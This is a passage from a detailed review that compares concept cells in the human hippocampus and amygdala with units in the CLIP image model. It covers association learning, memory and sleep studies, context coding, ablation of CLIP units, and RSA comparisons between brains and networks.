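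The main experiment took 25 to 30 minutes. Patients first saw each original picture six times. They then completed about 15 rounds in which they looked at the combined pictures, looked at the originals again, and chose the landmark that went with each person. Afterwards they saw each landmark and named the person who had been shown there. Finally, they repeated the first task.

One hippocampal neuron fired 13.1 spikes per second for a member of the patient's family and 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, about the same as when there was no picture. The patient learned to pair the two after seeing a single picture that combined them, once. From then on, the neuron fired 7.6 spikes per second for the tower alone. Its average response to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8, so it had not become more responsive to landmarks in general.

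Ison and colleagues recorded 613 units in 25 sessions, and 51 of them responded to at least one picture before learning. Of these, 21 (41%) began to respond to the paired picture. These units had to respond significantly to that picture after learning but not before, and their response to it had to increase more than their responses to the other pictures. With a 5% false alarm rate, two or three of the 51 would have met these criteria by chance. Eleven of the 21 were single units. Fourteen of the 21 originally responded to a person and began to respond to a landmark, and the other seven did the reverse.

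Familiarity with the pictures is a less likely explanation for the stronger responses, because it should also have increased responses to the unpaired pictures, which hardly changed across the 51 units. The instructions do not explain the difference either, because the 21 units responded more to the new partner in the final task than in the first, and the two tasks were identical.

Learning mostly affected neurons that already responded to one of the pictures. Among the 562 units that had not responded to any picture before learning, 12 responded to at least one afterwards, fewer than the 28 expected by chance. Only three of them showed a larger change for a pair than for the other pictures.

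Patients learned 98.3% of the pairs, typically after two rounds. To see whether the neurons changed equally suddenly, the researchers fitted a curve that, once scaled to run from 0 to 1, has this form:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

Here $x$ is the round, $\alpha$ is the round in which the patient learned the pair, and $\beta$ is the steepness. $\beta$ was 3.1 when the researchers aligned the recordings by the moment of learning and 1.6 when they aligned them by round number. With a steepness of 3.1, the response rises from 4% to 96% of its full increase between one round before learning and one round after. But the curve describes an average, and single responses were much noisier. The correlation between the neurons' responses and the patients' performance was only 0.25.

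### A new response or a reminder?

Once a patient has learned the pairing, the Eiffel Tower may bring the relative to mind, and the neuron could be responding to that thought. If so, it should respond later to the tower than to a picture of the relative. Ison and colleagues found no significant difference in latency for 13 of the 21 units. The other eight responded significantly later to the newly paired picture. One of these was a multi-unit that originally responded to the White House and came to respond to the beach volleyball player Kerri Walsh.

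The researchers conclude that most of the units had changed what they responded to directly, while the eight slower ones may reflect recall. Their conclusion is reasonable, but failing to find a difference in latency is weaker evidence than showing that the latencies are equal. Latencies vary from one showing to the next, and a short experiment could miss a modest delay in a single neuron.

It is also unclear how long the new responses last, because recordings change too much from day to day to follow the same neurons. Most of these responses probably fade. In the 2016 study of long-standing associations, a neuron that responded to one picture had only about a 4% chance of responding to a closely linked one. If 41% of neurons permanently began responding to each newly paired picture, they would soon become much less selective. Part of the difference between the two figures may come from the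 methods, since Ison and colleagues used a much less strict criterion for a response than De Falco and colleagues did.

### Relatives, researchers and strangers

In 2009, Viskontas and colleagues compared neurons' responses to pictures of people the patients knew personally, celebrities and strangers. According to a review by Rey and colleagues, pictures of the patients themselves, their relatives and the researchers working with them were the most likely to activate neurons, followed by pictures of celebrities and then strangers.

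Patients usually meet the researchers in hospital, so neurons that respond to the researchers must have started doing so within days, unless those neurons already responded to someone similar. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that neurons respond to a familiar concept the first time its picture appears in a session, so repetition during the experiments does not explain the responses.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the firing patterns that different faces produced across groups of neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. Faces that looked less alike produced more different patterns, and exposure to similar-looking faces made their patterns more distinct. So although learning brought the responses to the relative and the Eiffel Tower closer together, it can also push responses apart. CLIP's loss has both effects too, but it specifies which pairs should be close and which should be far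 apart, and nobody has identified an equivalent rule in the MTL.

Learning may also change the timing of neurons' spikes. In *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that familiarity was associated with how closely MTL neurons' spikes followed the theta rhythm, a slow oscillation in the brain's electrical activity. This timing carried information beyond that in the firing rate. A CLIP unit's activation has no timing, so learning can't change it in this way.

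### Where concept cells might come from

Researchers have proposed two accounts of how learning shapes concept cells. In one, each concept has an assembly, a group of neurons that respond to it. When a person learns that two things belong together, some neurons from one assembly start responding to the other thing, so the two assemblies overlap. Ison and colleagues interpret their results this way.

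Shared neurons let activity in one assembly spread to another, but if two assemblies shared nearly all their neurons, the brain could hardly tell the two concepts apart. If each assembly had a million neurons, the percentages from the 2016 study would imply that closely linked concepts share about 40,000 neurons and unrelated ones about 10,000.

This account explains how a concept cell starts responding to a second subject, but not how it came to respond to the first. *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* (2025) proposes that concept cells begin as index neurons. An index neuron encodes a whole episode, such as meeting a particular person in a particular café, rather than the person or the café separately.

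The proposal draws on research into engrams, the physical traces of memories. According to this research, neurons that are easily excited when something happens are more likely to become part of the memory of it, and reactivating a memory makes its neurons easier to excite. Suppose a neuron is part of the memory of meeting someone in a café. Seeing that person in a park reactivates the memory, so the neuron is likely to join the memory of the park too. After many such meetings, the person may be the only thing that all the neuron's memories have in common, which would make it a concept cell for that person.

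Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, reported index neurons, the kind of neuron that this proposal starts from. Patients imagined distinct episodes and later recalled them, and some neurons were active both times. Arruda and Quian Quiroga are not convinced that these neurons code whole episodes, because patients imagined and recalled each episode only once, and a neuron could have been responding to one person or thing in it. The experiments also did not include two episodes with the same person, which would have helped to show whether a neuron was responding to the episode or to the person.

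*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine patients learned four short stories, two about each of two people, with a different context in each story. The researchers recorded 737 units and, according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, found no evidence of neurons that coded a person and context together.

This is evidence against index neurons as a general explanation of memory, but weaker evidence against the 2025 proposal that concept cells develop from index neurons. The researchers chose people who already activated a neuron. If the proposal is right, the concept cells for these people may have lost their dependence on context long before the experiment. A better test would use someone the patient has only just met. A neuron that started as an index neuron should at first respond to that person only in the original setting, then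 in more and more settings. A neuron that started as a concept cell should respond to the person in any setting from the beginning, and might later respond to associated people or places too.

CLIP's training resembles the 2025 proposal in that pictures of Trump also vary in setting while he stays the same. But the captions give CLIP an explicit clue about what the pictures share, whereas a person can become familiar with a neighbour's face without learning the neighbour's name.

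### Billions of pictures and a few minutes

Radford and colleagues calculate that viewing the 12.8 billion images CLIP processed in training would take 405 years at one per second. Even a name that appeared in only 20,000 captions came up 640,000 times over the 32 passes through the training data, whereas patients needed about two rounds to learn a new pairing.

The contrast exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the patients had spent their lives learning to see and already knew many of the people and places. A 30-year-old who took in one view per second for 16 hours a day would have had about 630 million views. That is about a twentieth of CLIP's total, counting repeats, but more than the number of different pictures in its training set.

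A fairer comparison is how quickly CLIP and people learn something new once they can already recognise most things. Radford and colleagues tested this in CLIP by fitting simple classifiers to its existing features, using a few labelled pictures of each category. On average, classifiers given one picture per category did worse than CLIP did from the category's name alone, and they needed four to match it. The researchers point out that people usually improve a lot after seeing a first example.

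Neither fitting a classifier in this way nor running pictures through the model changes CLIP's units, because the weights OpenAI released are fixed. Showing RN50x4 the same person in front of the Eiffel Tower a thousand times would not change its response to the tower alone. It also can't have a unit for someone who first appeared in public after 2019. The patients, by contrast, had neurons that responded to researchers they had known for days and to relatives who may hardly appear on the internet.

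Researchers could run a version of the 2015 experiment on CLIP by resuming its training. They could train a copy on a few captioned pictures that combine Trump with an unfamiliar landmark, and test after each step whether the Trump unit had begun to respond to the landmark alone. They would also need to test its responses to other landmarks, as Ison and colleagues did. A new response to the paired landmark would show that CLIP's units can also acquire associations, though through a rule that adjusts the whole network to reduce a known error.

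Nobody has recorded a concept cell from a patient's first meeting with someone until it responded reliably to that person, because researchers can't yet follow one neuron for that long. They could learn part of how the response develops by showing a patient photographs of a new member of the hospital staff before the two meet and at intervals afterwards. Learning would be easier to track in CLIP, because researchers can save copies of a model throughout its training and test whether a unit responds first to a person's face, to drawings or to the printed name.

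## Testing what the responses are for

A neuron that helps a patient remember meeting someone could respond to exactly the same pictures as a CLIP unit that helps match that person's photograph with a caption. Similar tuning therefore doesn't show similar function. To find out what concept cells do, researchers record them while patients read, compare things, memorise and sleep. With CLIP, they can change a unit and see how the output changes.

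### Reading "he" and thinking of Shrek

Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, tested whether a concept cell that responds to a particular person also responds to a pronoun referring to that person. According to PsyPost's *Concept cells and pronouns*, the researchers recorded neurons in the hippocampus of 22 patients. The patients first looked at pictures of familiar people. They then read a sentence that introduced two characters, such as Shrek and Fiona, and a second sentence in which "he" or "she" did something. Afterward, they answered a question about who had done it.

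A neuron that responded to Shrek's name fired again at the word "he" when "he" meant Shrek. The word's appearance can't explain this, because "he" refers to someone else in another sentence. The firing could still be left over from reading "Shrek" a moment earlier. To test this, Dijksterhuis and colleagues included sentences that mentioned the neuron's preferred person but used a pronoun for the other character. They analysed 307 hippocampal units from 49 sessions, including units with no preference for one name.

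The firing was also related to what patients understood. PsyPost reports that patients were more likely to answer correctly when the neuron responded strongly to the pronoun. In some sentences, "he" could refer to either of two male characters, and patients chose the one they had imagined. A Shrek neuron responded more strongly to the name "Shrek" when the patient later chose Shrek.

This response came before the pronoun, so the choice can't have caused it. But the patient may have been paying more attention to Shrek, which could have both increased the firing and made Shrek the natural person to picture.

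### Comparing a strawberry with a tie

In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021), Bausch, Niediek and colleagues had twelve patients compare pictures. Each trial began with a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?". The patient then saw two of four pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that fit the question. Of 2,512 recorded neurons, 61 counted as concept neurons because they responded to only one of the four pictures and responded more strongly to questions that named its subject.

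One of these neurons responded to a picture of a tie but not normally to one of a strawberry. When the strawberry came after the tie and the patient had to compare them, the neuron also fired while the strawberry was on screen. Thirty-three of the 61 neurons responded to non-preferred pictures in this way, about 400 milliseconds later than they responded to their preferred picture.

Two control tasks used the same sequence of events. In one, patients ignored the pictures and counted red crosses that appeared between them. In the other, they compared both pictures with a third thing named in the question. The strawberry no longer activated the tie neuron in either task, even when it came right after the tie. But when the question named the tie, the neuron fired during both pictures that followed. Roughly a quarter to a third of the concept neurons did the same.

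The delayed responses also depended on the question patients were asked. They were clear when patients compared the things in the pictures, but not significantly different from zero when patients judged which picture was brighter. The neurons therefore seem to become active when the patient needs to think about what the first picture showed, not whenever the patient has to remember something about it.

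The tie neuron's response to a strawberry changed with the patient's task, whereas the activation of a unit in CLIP's image encoder depends only on the picture. If a user asks CLIP a different question, the new words go through the text encoder and don't affect the image units.

### Pictures that patients later remembered

If concept cells help form memories, they should behave differently when a memory forms than when it doesn't. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, recorded 3,681 units while 13 patients learned where pictures appeared on a nine-square grid. After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the patients saw each picture again and tapped the square where it had been. A program adjusted the difficulty so that they got about half right.

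Neurons that responded to particular pictures fired more when the patient later remembered the location. The difference in average firing, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), peaked at 0.36 in the amygdala, 0.33 in the hippocampus and 0.21 in the entorhinal cortex. The parahippocampal cortex showed no such effect for pictures. However, 8.8% of its neurons responded to particular squares, and for these neurons the difference reached 0.60.

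Mackay and colleagues did not test whether the picture neurons responded to names. They expect most of these neurons to be concept cells, because 53 to 77% of similar neurons in earlier studies passed tests of invariance or abstraction.

Most of the difference in firing between remembered and forgotten trials came after the initial peak of the response, which suggests that the neurons do more than register what is in the picture. However, patients could have been more alert on some trials, which would improve memory and might also increase firing. In the entorhinal cortex, unselective neurons, which responded to neither pictures nor squares, already differed between remembered and forgotten trials before the picture appeared, which is a hint of such an effect. After it appeared, the only significant difference in unselective neurons was a small one (0.14) in the entorhinal cortex, so alertness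 could explain the result only if it affected selective neurons more.

Concept cells don't seem to need to keep firing for a memory to survive. Mackay and colleagues found no difference in firing during the 15 seconds of counting between neurons whose preferred picture the patient later remembered and those whose preferred picture the patient forgot. In the comparison task, neurons could fall silent and then respond again. Bausch and colleagues suggest that temporary changes in the connections between neurons hold the information in the meantime.

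By contrast, Dijksterhuis's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Small neurons, big concepts*, reports persistent firing for items patients were holding in working memory, including items that were not their current priority. The counting task may explain the disagreement, since Mackay and colleagues designed it to stop patients from rehearsing.

### A story overnight

The 2026 study by Niediek and colleagues recorded concept neurons while patients recalled a story and while they slept. In the evening, 17 patients learned a story built from 6 to 12 pictures, most or all of which had activated one of their neurons, and practised recalling the pictures in order. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared as feedback, while the patient was recalling it with nothing relevant on the screen.

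The researchers then looked for the same neurons firing together during sleep. They were especially interested in ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus that accompany the replay of experiences in rodents. They counted each neuron's spikes in quarter-second windows and calculated how closely the counts of two neurons rose and fell together. During ripples in slow-wave sleep, the average correlation was 0.182 for pairs of hippocampal concept cells (only 13 pairs) and 0.040 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates.

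Niediek and colleagues conclude that sleep reactivates the contents of the story. This is plausible, but the unresponsive neurons are not an ideal control, because concept cells might fire together more than other neurons whether or not their subjects appear in the same story. Concept cells for people who were not in the story would be a better control.

The researchers also examined 114 pairs of selective neurons, which responded to one picture but not necessarily to its name. Pairs that fired together during recall also tended to do so during slow-wave sleep, with a correlation of 0.202, compared with 0.220 for the period before patients learned the story. Only the sleep correlation was statistically significant, but it came from about 110 pairs and the earlier one from 53. The researchers also split the pairs into two halves by how much they fired together during recall. The halves differed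 during sleep but not before learning, though the earlier period again had fewer pairs. So the story may have strengthened the link between these neurons, but some of that link could have existed already.

The order of events in the story did not carry over into sleep. Rodent place cells fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and during later sleep they can fire in the order the animal visited those spots. Many pairs of human neurons also had a preferred firing order in sleep, but in the hippocampus it matched the order of the story for only 11 of 28 pairs. If each pair's order were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

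A significant result required at least 20 of the 28 pairs to match. The study is therefore evidence against faithful replay, in which nearly all pairs would match, but it could easily have missed a weak tendency to match.

Niediek and colleagues think the species differ because their neurons acquire content differently. A rat's place cells may already be connected in a sequence, which the brain assigns to locations as the animal explores. The patients' concept cells responded to their subjects before the story put those subjects in order.

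It is also unclear whether the activity during sleep helped patients remember, because they forgot very little. They recalled 93.9% of the items correctly the next morning.

### One person in two stories

Remembering an event requires more than knowing who was there. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), Hernan Rey and colleagues used four stories to test whether neurons distinguish between two events that involve the same person. Each story gave a time, a place, a person and something that happened. In one, the narrator travels to the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan. Patients saw the stories in pictures and text, then had to recall each one from the picture that represented its time.

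During learning, 33 units responded more to one of the session's two subjects, usually a person and sometimes a place. The response was about the same in both stories for 32 of them (97%). The team could record 22 of these units during recall, and all 22 (100%) showed no difference between the two stories. But only 16 of them still distinguished between the two subjects during recall, so the 100% includes six units that did not clearly respond to either.

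The researchers also tested for equivalence, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two responses are the same. At least 95% of the responses without a significant difference were statistically equivalent. During learning, a program that used all the neurons recorded in a session identified who a story was about in 84% of cases. It picked the right story from that person's stories only 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

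These results suggest that a concept cell takes part in many memories of the same person and doesn't stand for any one memory, so something else must distinguish the two stories. The results are also evidence against conjunctive coding, in which a neuron responds to one person in one setting.

In their 2026 study, Bausch and colleagues looked for that missing information with the same kind of comparison task, treating the question as the context. They recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients and tested whether each neuron's firing during the pictures depended on the picture, on the question or on both:

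| | Depended on the question | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Depended on the picture** | 73 | 524 |
| **Did not** | 127 | 2,385 |

One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question, while another fired for every picture after the question "Older?". The researchers call the picture neurons and the question neurons largely separate populations, which is fair, since 88% of the picture neurons showed no overall effect of the question. But 73 neurons had both properties, when only about 38 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Neurons that code content are therefore more likely than other neurons to be sensitive to context too.

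The 73 neurons are not necessarily conjunctive, because a neuron that fires for a hamburger, and somewhat more after one question than after others, still codes the hamburger. Only 50 neurons (1.6%) responded to specific combinations, such as a train after the question "Brighter?" but not after other questions. Such neurons are rare, but they do exist, since only about three would be expected by chance.

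The activity was also related to behaviour, as programs could use it to identify the picture and the question more accurately when patients gave the objectively right answer. Bausch and colleagues propose that the brain combines picture and question by making separate neurons fire together. During the task, picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex began to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus, and this pattern continued after the task. This finding comes from 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and was significant in sessions from only two of them.

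The two studies differ on whether context can be detected in the recordings. Rey and colleagues found almost no neurons that distinguished between stories, while Bausch and colleagues could identify the question from neurons pooled across sessions with 87% accuracy, when guessing would give 20%. The questions changed what patients had to do with each picture, whereas a story about meeting Jackie Chan at a waterfall doesn't change his identity. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe may represent a task more readily than a background. In both studies, most neurons that responded to a particular person or thing responded similarly across contexts.

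Goh and colleagues report that CLIP's Trump unit also responds strongly to him in many different settings, but in CLIP the setting is always part of the picture. The patients saw a picture that looked the same each time, and had to remember the story or the question and connect it with that picture.

### Raising and removing a CLIP unit

None of these experiments changed a neuron's firing to test the effect. Researchers can do this with a CLIP unit by adding to its activation or setting it to zero while leaving the rest of the network alone. They can also read the weights that connect the unit to the output, whereas nobody has a map of where a patient's neuron sends its signals.

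As in the search for units that match a caption, the match is roughly $x^{T}Wt$, where $x$ lists the unit activations and $Wt$ the caption's weight for each unit. Adding $\delta$ to unit $k$ therefore changes the match by

$$\Delta = \delta\,(Wt)_k$$

Removing a unit changes the score for an image and caption by $-x_k(Wt)_k$, where $x_k$ is the unit's activation and $(Wt)_k$ is its weight for the caption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of Trump scores 24 with a caption naming Trump and 21 with one naming Mike Pence. The Trump unit's activation is 20, and its weights for the two captions are 0.3 and 0.1. Without the unit, the scores fall by 6 and 2, to 18 and 19, and CLIP picks the Pence caption. If the weights were equal, both scores would fall by the same amount and CLIP's choice wouldn't change, however active the unit was.

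The formula leaves out one step. Before CLIP compares a picture with a caption, an attention layer combines the activations from different positions:

$$y = W_o W_v \sum_i A_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ lists the activations at position $i$, $W_o$ and $W_v$ are fixed, and $A_i$ is the weight that the layer gives to that position. Each $A_i$ depends on the activations, so raising a unit's activation can also change how much weight the layer gives to each part of the picture.

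Goh and colleagues checked their results by raising the activation of each emotion's top unit on a blank image. This improved the image's match with the emotion word, which shows that the unit can cause a better match by itself. But they had chosen each unit because its weights favoured that word, so the improvement was expected. A blank image also lacks the other content that might compete with the unit in a real photograph.

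Typographic attacks test CLIP under conditions closer to ordinary use, since they change its answer by adding a word to a photograph. But the word changes the responses of many units at once, so a successful attack can't show how much any one unit contributed.

The effect of removing a unit is harder to interpret. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found that other units can compensate for a missing one, so the output may change little even if the unit normally contributes to it. They also found that a unit matters on under 2% of images, so a test on a general collection of photographs could miss its role.

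More recent work has edited many units at once or changed learned directions. In 2025, Bu and Gandelsman forced every unit in RN50x16 to make one fixed contribution. Accuracy fell only modestly, but because they changed all the units together, the test can't show what any one of them does. In the same year, Pach, Karthik and colleagues changed features that a sparse autoencoder had found in CLIP's image encoder. This altered the text written by LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP, without any change to the language model itself, so features in the encoder can affect more than a caption score.

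These results don't establish what the Trump or Spider-Man unit does. To find out, researchers could remove the Trump unit and measure separately how well CLIP matches his name to photographs, caricatures and images of the written name. If the unit contributes to all three matches in the same way, all three should get worse. They should also test photographs of Pence, because the unit's weak response to him might help CLIP recognise him or might make no difference. Removing other units with similar average activations would show how much the matches worsen when any comparably active unit is removed.

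### One pass per picture

Most of the human experiments have no counterpart in CLIP's image encoder. It processes each picture in a single forward pass, meaning that activations move through the layers once to produce the encoding. Nothing carries over to the next picture, so the Trump unit's activation for a blank image is the same whether or not a photograph of Trump came before it.

The encoder therefore can't recall someone who isn't in the picture, keep a person in memory during a delay or reactivate a story in sleep. An image of the word "he" can't activate its Spider-Man unit just because the previous image named Spider-Man. Researchers could put the name and the pronoun in one image, but that would test whether CLIP can read a passage while the name is still visible.

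Researchers could also connect the encoder to a system that keeps a record of earlier pictures, as a chatbot does. Such a system might identify whom "he" refers to, but the memory would be in the record and the language model that uses it, and the CLIP unit would still respond only to the current picture.

CLIP saw the same pictures repeatedly during training, but this differs from replay in sleep because the training program supplied the pictures each time, whereas the sleeping patients saw nothing. Since CLIP has no recall or sleep, the evidence linking concept cells to memory can't be extended to it, though its units could still be tuned in the same way as concept cells.

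### What would count as proof

Studies link the firing of concept cells to things people do, such as understanding a pronoun or remembering a location. The controls rule out many explanations based on what patients saw, and some of the activity comes before the behaviour it predicts. But attention or activity elsewhere in the brain could cause both the firing and the behaviour. A neuron that fires more before successful recall might be helping to produce the memory, or it might be responding to other neurons that produce it.

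The causal evidence is much stronger for CLIP than for concept cells, but it is narrower. Raising a unit's activation can show that the unit improves the match between an image and a word. This tests the unit's function directly, because CLIP was trained to match images with captions. It does not test whether the unit would support memory in a system that had memory.

Brain damage provides causal evidence in people, though it affects far more than a single neuron. H.M.'s surgery showed that losing medial temporal tissue can badly impair the formation of new memories. Bausch and colleagues' 2021 paper cites studies that associate hippocampal damage with difficulty remembering relations between things. This difficulty can appear even over short periods, especially when people have a lot to remember or other items interfere.

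This fits the idea that concept cells help link things in memory. But damage to the hippocampus destroys concept cells along with neurons that represent context and many neurons whose role nobody knows, so its effects can show that the region matters but not which of its cells do.

Animal experiments can be more precise. Niediek and colleagues cite mouse studies that used optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light. Weakening the theta rhythm during REM sleep worsened the animals' memory, while silencing one type of neuron during REM sleep improved it. Even these studies changed a rhythm or a whole class of cells, rather than neurons selected for what they respond to.

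Doctors can stimulate a patient's brain through implanted electrodes, but the current affects many cells and fibres around the tip. The wire that recorded the Jennifer Aniston neuron also recorded one that responded to Kobe Bryant, and it would have missed others nearby. If stimulation there made the patient think of Aniston, it would show that stimulating the surrounding tissue could bring her to mind, but not that this neuron was responsible.

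In a more informative experiment, researchers would stimulate several sites where they had already found concept cells for different people, without telling the patient which site was being stimulated. If the patient repeatedly thought of the person who matched the site, this would be much better evidence that the cells play a causal role. A negative result would be only weak evidence against one, because neighbouring neurons respond to unrelated things and perhaps a million neurons elsewhere represent the same person.

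## Giving a model and a brain the same stimuli

The 2021 comparison between the Halle Berry neuron and CLIP's Spider-Man unit used examples from separate experiments with different pictures. Researchers have since shown people and models the same pictures and measured how well their responses agree. Most used brain scans, and the few who recorded single neurons compared them with models other than CLIP.

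### Two ways to compare responses

A brain region and a network layer have different numbers of units, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing distances between pictures. Researchers calculate how different the brain's responses are for each pair of pictures, do the same for the model, and correlate the two lists. In this invented example, model A groups pictures by subject and model B groups them by style:

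| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry photograph, Berry drawing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Tower photograph, tower drawing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Berry photograph, tower photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Berry drawing, tower drawing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Berry photograph, tower drawing | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Berry drawing, tower photograph | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The correlation with the brain is 0.95 for model A and −0.24 for model B.

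A high score doesn't mean the two systems have similar units. Suppose one unit responds only to Berry and another only to the tower, so the activations for the two subjects are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both points by 45 degrees gives about (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). They are as far apart as before, but neither unit now responds to only one subject. RSA with ordinary distances therefore can't distinguish a layer with a dedicated unit for each subject from a layer with none. The distances also depend most on whatever a model represents most strongly. *Representation Biases* warns that this strength can reflect how simple or common a feature is, rather than how much it matters.

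An encoding model instead predicts the response of a single neuron, or of one small patch of a brain scan, as a weighted sum of the model's activations:

$$\hat{r}_i = b + \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the activation of unit $k$ for picture $i$. Researchers choose $b$ and the weights $w_k$ to fit the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then test the predictions on the rest. They need these held-out pictures because a model with more units than pictures can usually fit any responses perfectly, even random ones. Even a good prediction can combine hundreds of units, none of which behaves like the neuron.

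### CLIP and the hippocampus

Choksi and colleagues used RSA to test whether CLIP explains activity in the hippocampus better than models trained only on pictures or only on text. They presented the work at a workshop in 2021, and a 2022 version reached the same conclusion.

The brain data came from a public set of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Five healthy people had looked at ImageNet pictures and pressed a button whenever a picture repeated. Choksi and colleagues used only the 50 pictures that each person had seen 35 times, which gives 1,225 pairs. They compared 15 models:

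| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Multimodal | CLIP's image encoder, TSM, VirTex, ICMLM |
| Visual | ResNet-50, BiT-M, three networks trained to resist tiny image changes, three trained on stylised pictures |
| Language | GPT-2, BERT, CLIP's text encoder |

All the image networks shared the basic ResNet-50 design, so size doesn't explain their differences. The language models received the words "a photo of" and the picture's label, which carry much less information than the picture. One of these models, CLIP's text encoder, had learned from captioned pictures, so the language group wasn't purely linguistic.

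The hippocampal data were poor. The researchers estimated the noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to get, by correlating different people's lists of distances. It was between 0.2 and 0.6 in the more visual regions but −0.012 in the hippocampus, where the five people's lists had no measurable similarity. The hippocampal ceiling rose above chance when they kept only the 30 voxels (small cubes of tissue) with the strongest responses, and fell again when they added more. They used those 30 for the main analysis and divided each model's score by the ceiling.

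In the hippocampus, the multimodal models as a group scored significantly higher than the visual and the language models. No difference between individual models was significant, including the one between CLIP and ResNet-50. The multimodal group also reached the noise ceiling, which no group did in any other region. Choksi and colleagues concluded that being multimodal is a key part of what lets a network explain hippocampal activity.

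The comparison between CLIP and ResNet-50 had little chance of reaching statistical significance with only five people. It used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and a two-sided version of that test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 for five pairs of scores, even if CLIP scores higher in every person.

The group result, by contrast, probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it used Welch's t-test, which assumes independent scores. All the scores came from the same five brains, and six of the eight visual models were variants of two training methods. Reaching the ceiling is also less impressive when the ceiling is low, because a model then only has to match a brain as well as one noisy brain matches another.

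The advantage was also significant in the fusiform region, a part of the visual cortex outside the MTL, so it was not specific to the hippocampus either.

### Captions or training data?

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, whereas ResNet-50 learned from just over a million labelled ones. If CLIP matches the brain better, the cause could be the captions, the number of pictures or what they show. Choksi and colleagues partly controlled for this by including BiT-M, which learned from more labelled pictures than ResNet-50, and two multimodal models that learned from far fewer captioned pictures than CLIP. But the content of the pictures still varied between models.

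A better-controlled test uses SLIP, a family of models from Meta trained on the same pictures with or without captions. According to *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, such comparisons gave mixed results for predicting activity in the human visual system. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 models and found that purely visual and caption-trained models predicted visual cortex about equally well when other factors were held constant, and that the pictures a model was trained on made more difference.

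Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, are more confident that language matters. They compared CLIP with two other networks of the same design and found that CLIP matched visual cortex better. Because a model's fit to the brain can't by itself show why the two agree, they also studied stroke patients. Damage to the connections between visual cortex and a language region was associated with a poorer match to CLIP. The patient results are better evidence that language has an influence than a model comparison alone, though they concern visual cortex rather than concept cells.

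If a language model predicts a brain area's responses to pictures, that doesn't show that the area uses language. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report that large language models also accurately predict visual activity in macaques, which have no language. A description of a picture contains information about what the picture shows, and any animal that sees the picture may represent some of the same information.

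The way researchers construct the text can even reverse a result. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, measured how much a visual model improved predictions that a language model had made from a description of the picture:

$$\Delta_V(L) = r(V+L) - r(L)$$

Here $r(L)$ is the accuracy with text alone and $r(V+L)$ is the accuracy with both. Nadolskis and colleagues varied the text while keeping the pictures, brain data and visual model the same. In brain areas that respond to places, the visual model added 0.012 more accuracy in one person and 0.015 more in the other when the text was one short caption rather than a description of about 41 words. When the text was four captions joined to about the length of that description, the visual model added 0.031 and 0.023 less than it did with the description. The study included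 only two people and didn't test the hippocampus, but the effects that researchers interpret in such comparisons are often small too.

Even with better controls, fMRI couldn't identify individual concept cells, because each voxel averages the activity of many thousands of neurons. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is why they compared whole patterns of activity. Their participants also saw only pictures, so the study couldn't test whether a hippocampal response to a person also occurs when participants see or hear the person's name.

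### A face network and 667 neurons

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compared single neurons in eight patients with the face-recognition network VGG-16, using the same 500 photographs of 50 celebrities for both. The researchers recorded 667 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, and the firing of 76 of them (11%) varied with the celebrity shown.

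The researchers averaged the responses to each celebrity's ten photographs and compared the distances between celebrities, as in RSA. The distances between the neurons' responses matched those in the network's later layers, most closely at the output layer, which identifies the person. Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex matched the last layers less well than the ones before them. This fits the idea that the MTL processes a person's identity at a later stage than visual cortex does.

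The main human analysis used only the ten celebrities that the most neurons responded to, which gives 45 pairs. The pattern was similar with all 50 celebrities, so the choice of those ten probably doesn't explain it.

VGG-16 was trained without captions, so if it can match the arrangement of celebrities in the MTL, a similar match for CLIP would not show that CLIP's multimodal units were responsible. VGG-16 could also tell the celebrities apart in cartoon versions of the photographs, though less accurately. The patients didn't see the cartoons or any written names, so the comparison with neurons covers only photographs.

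### What the 2026 study measured

In *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,770 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 15 patients. They recorded 1,237 of the neurons while the patients looked at 500 ImageNet pictures from 50 categories, and the other 533 while they looked at 500 pictures from ten categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

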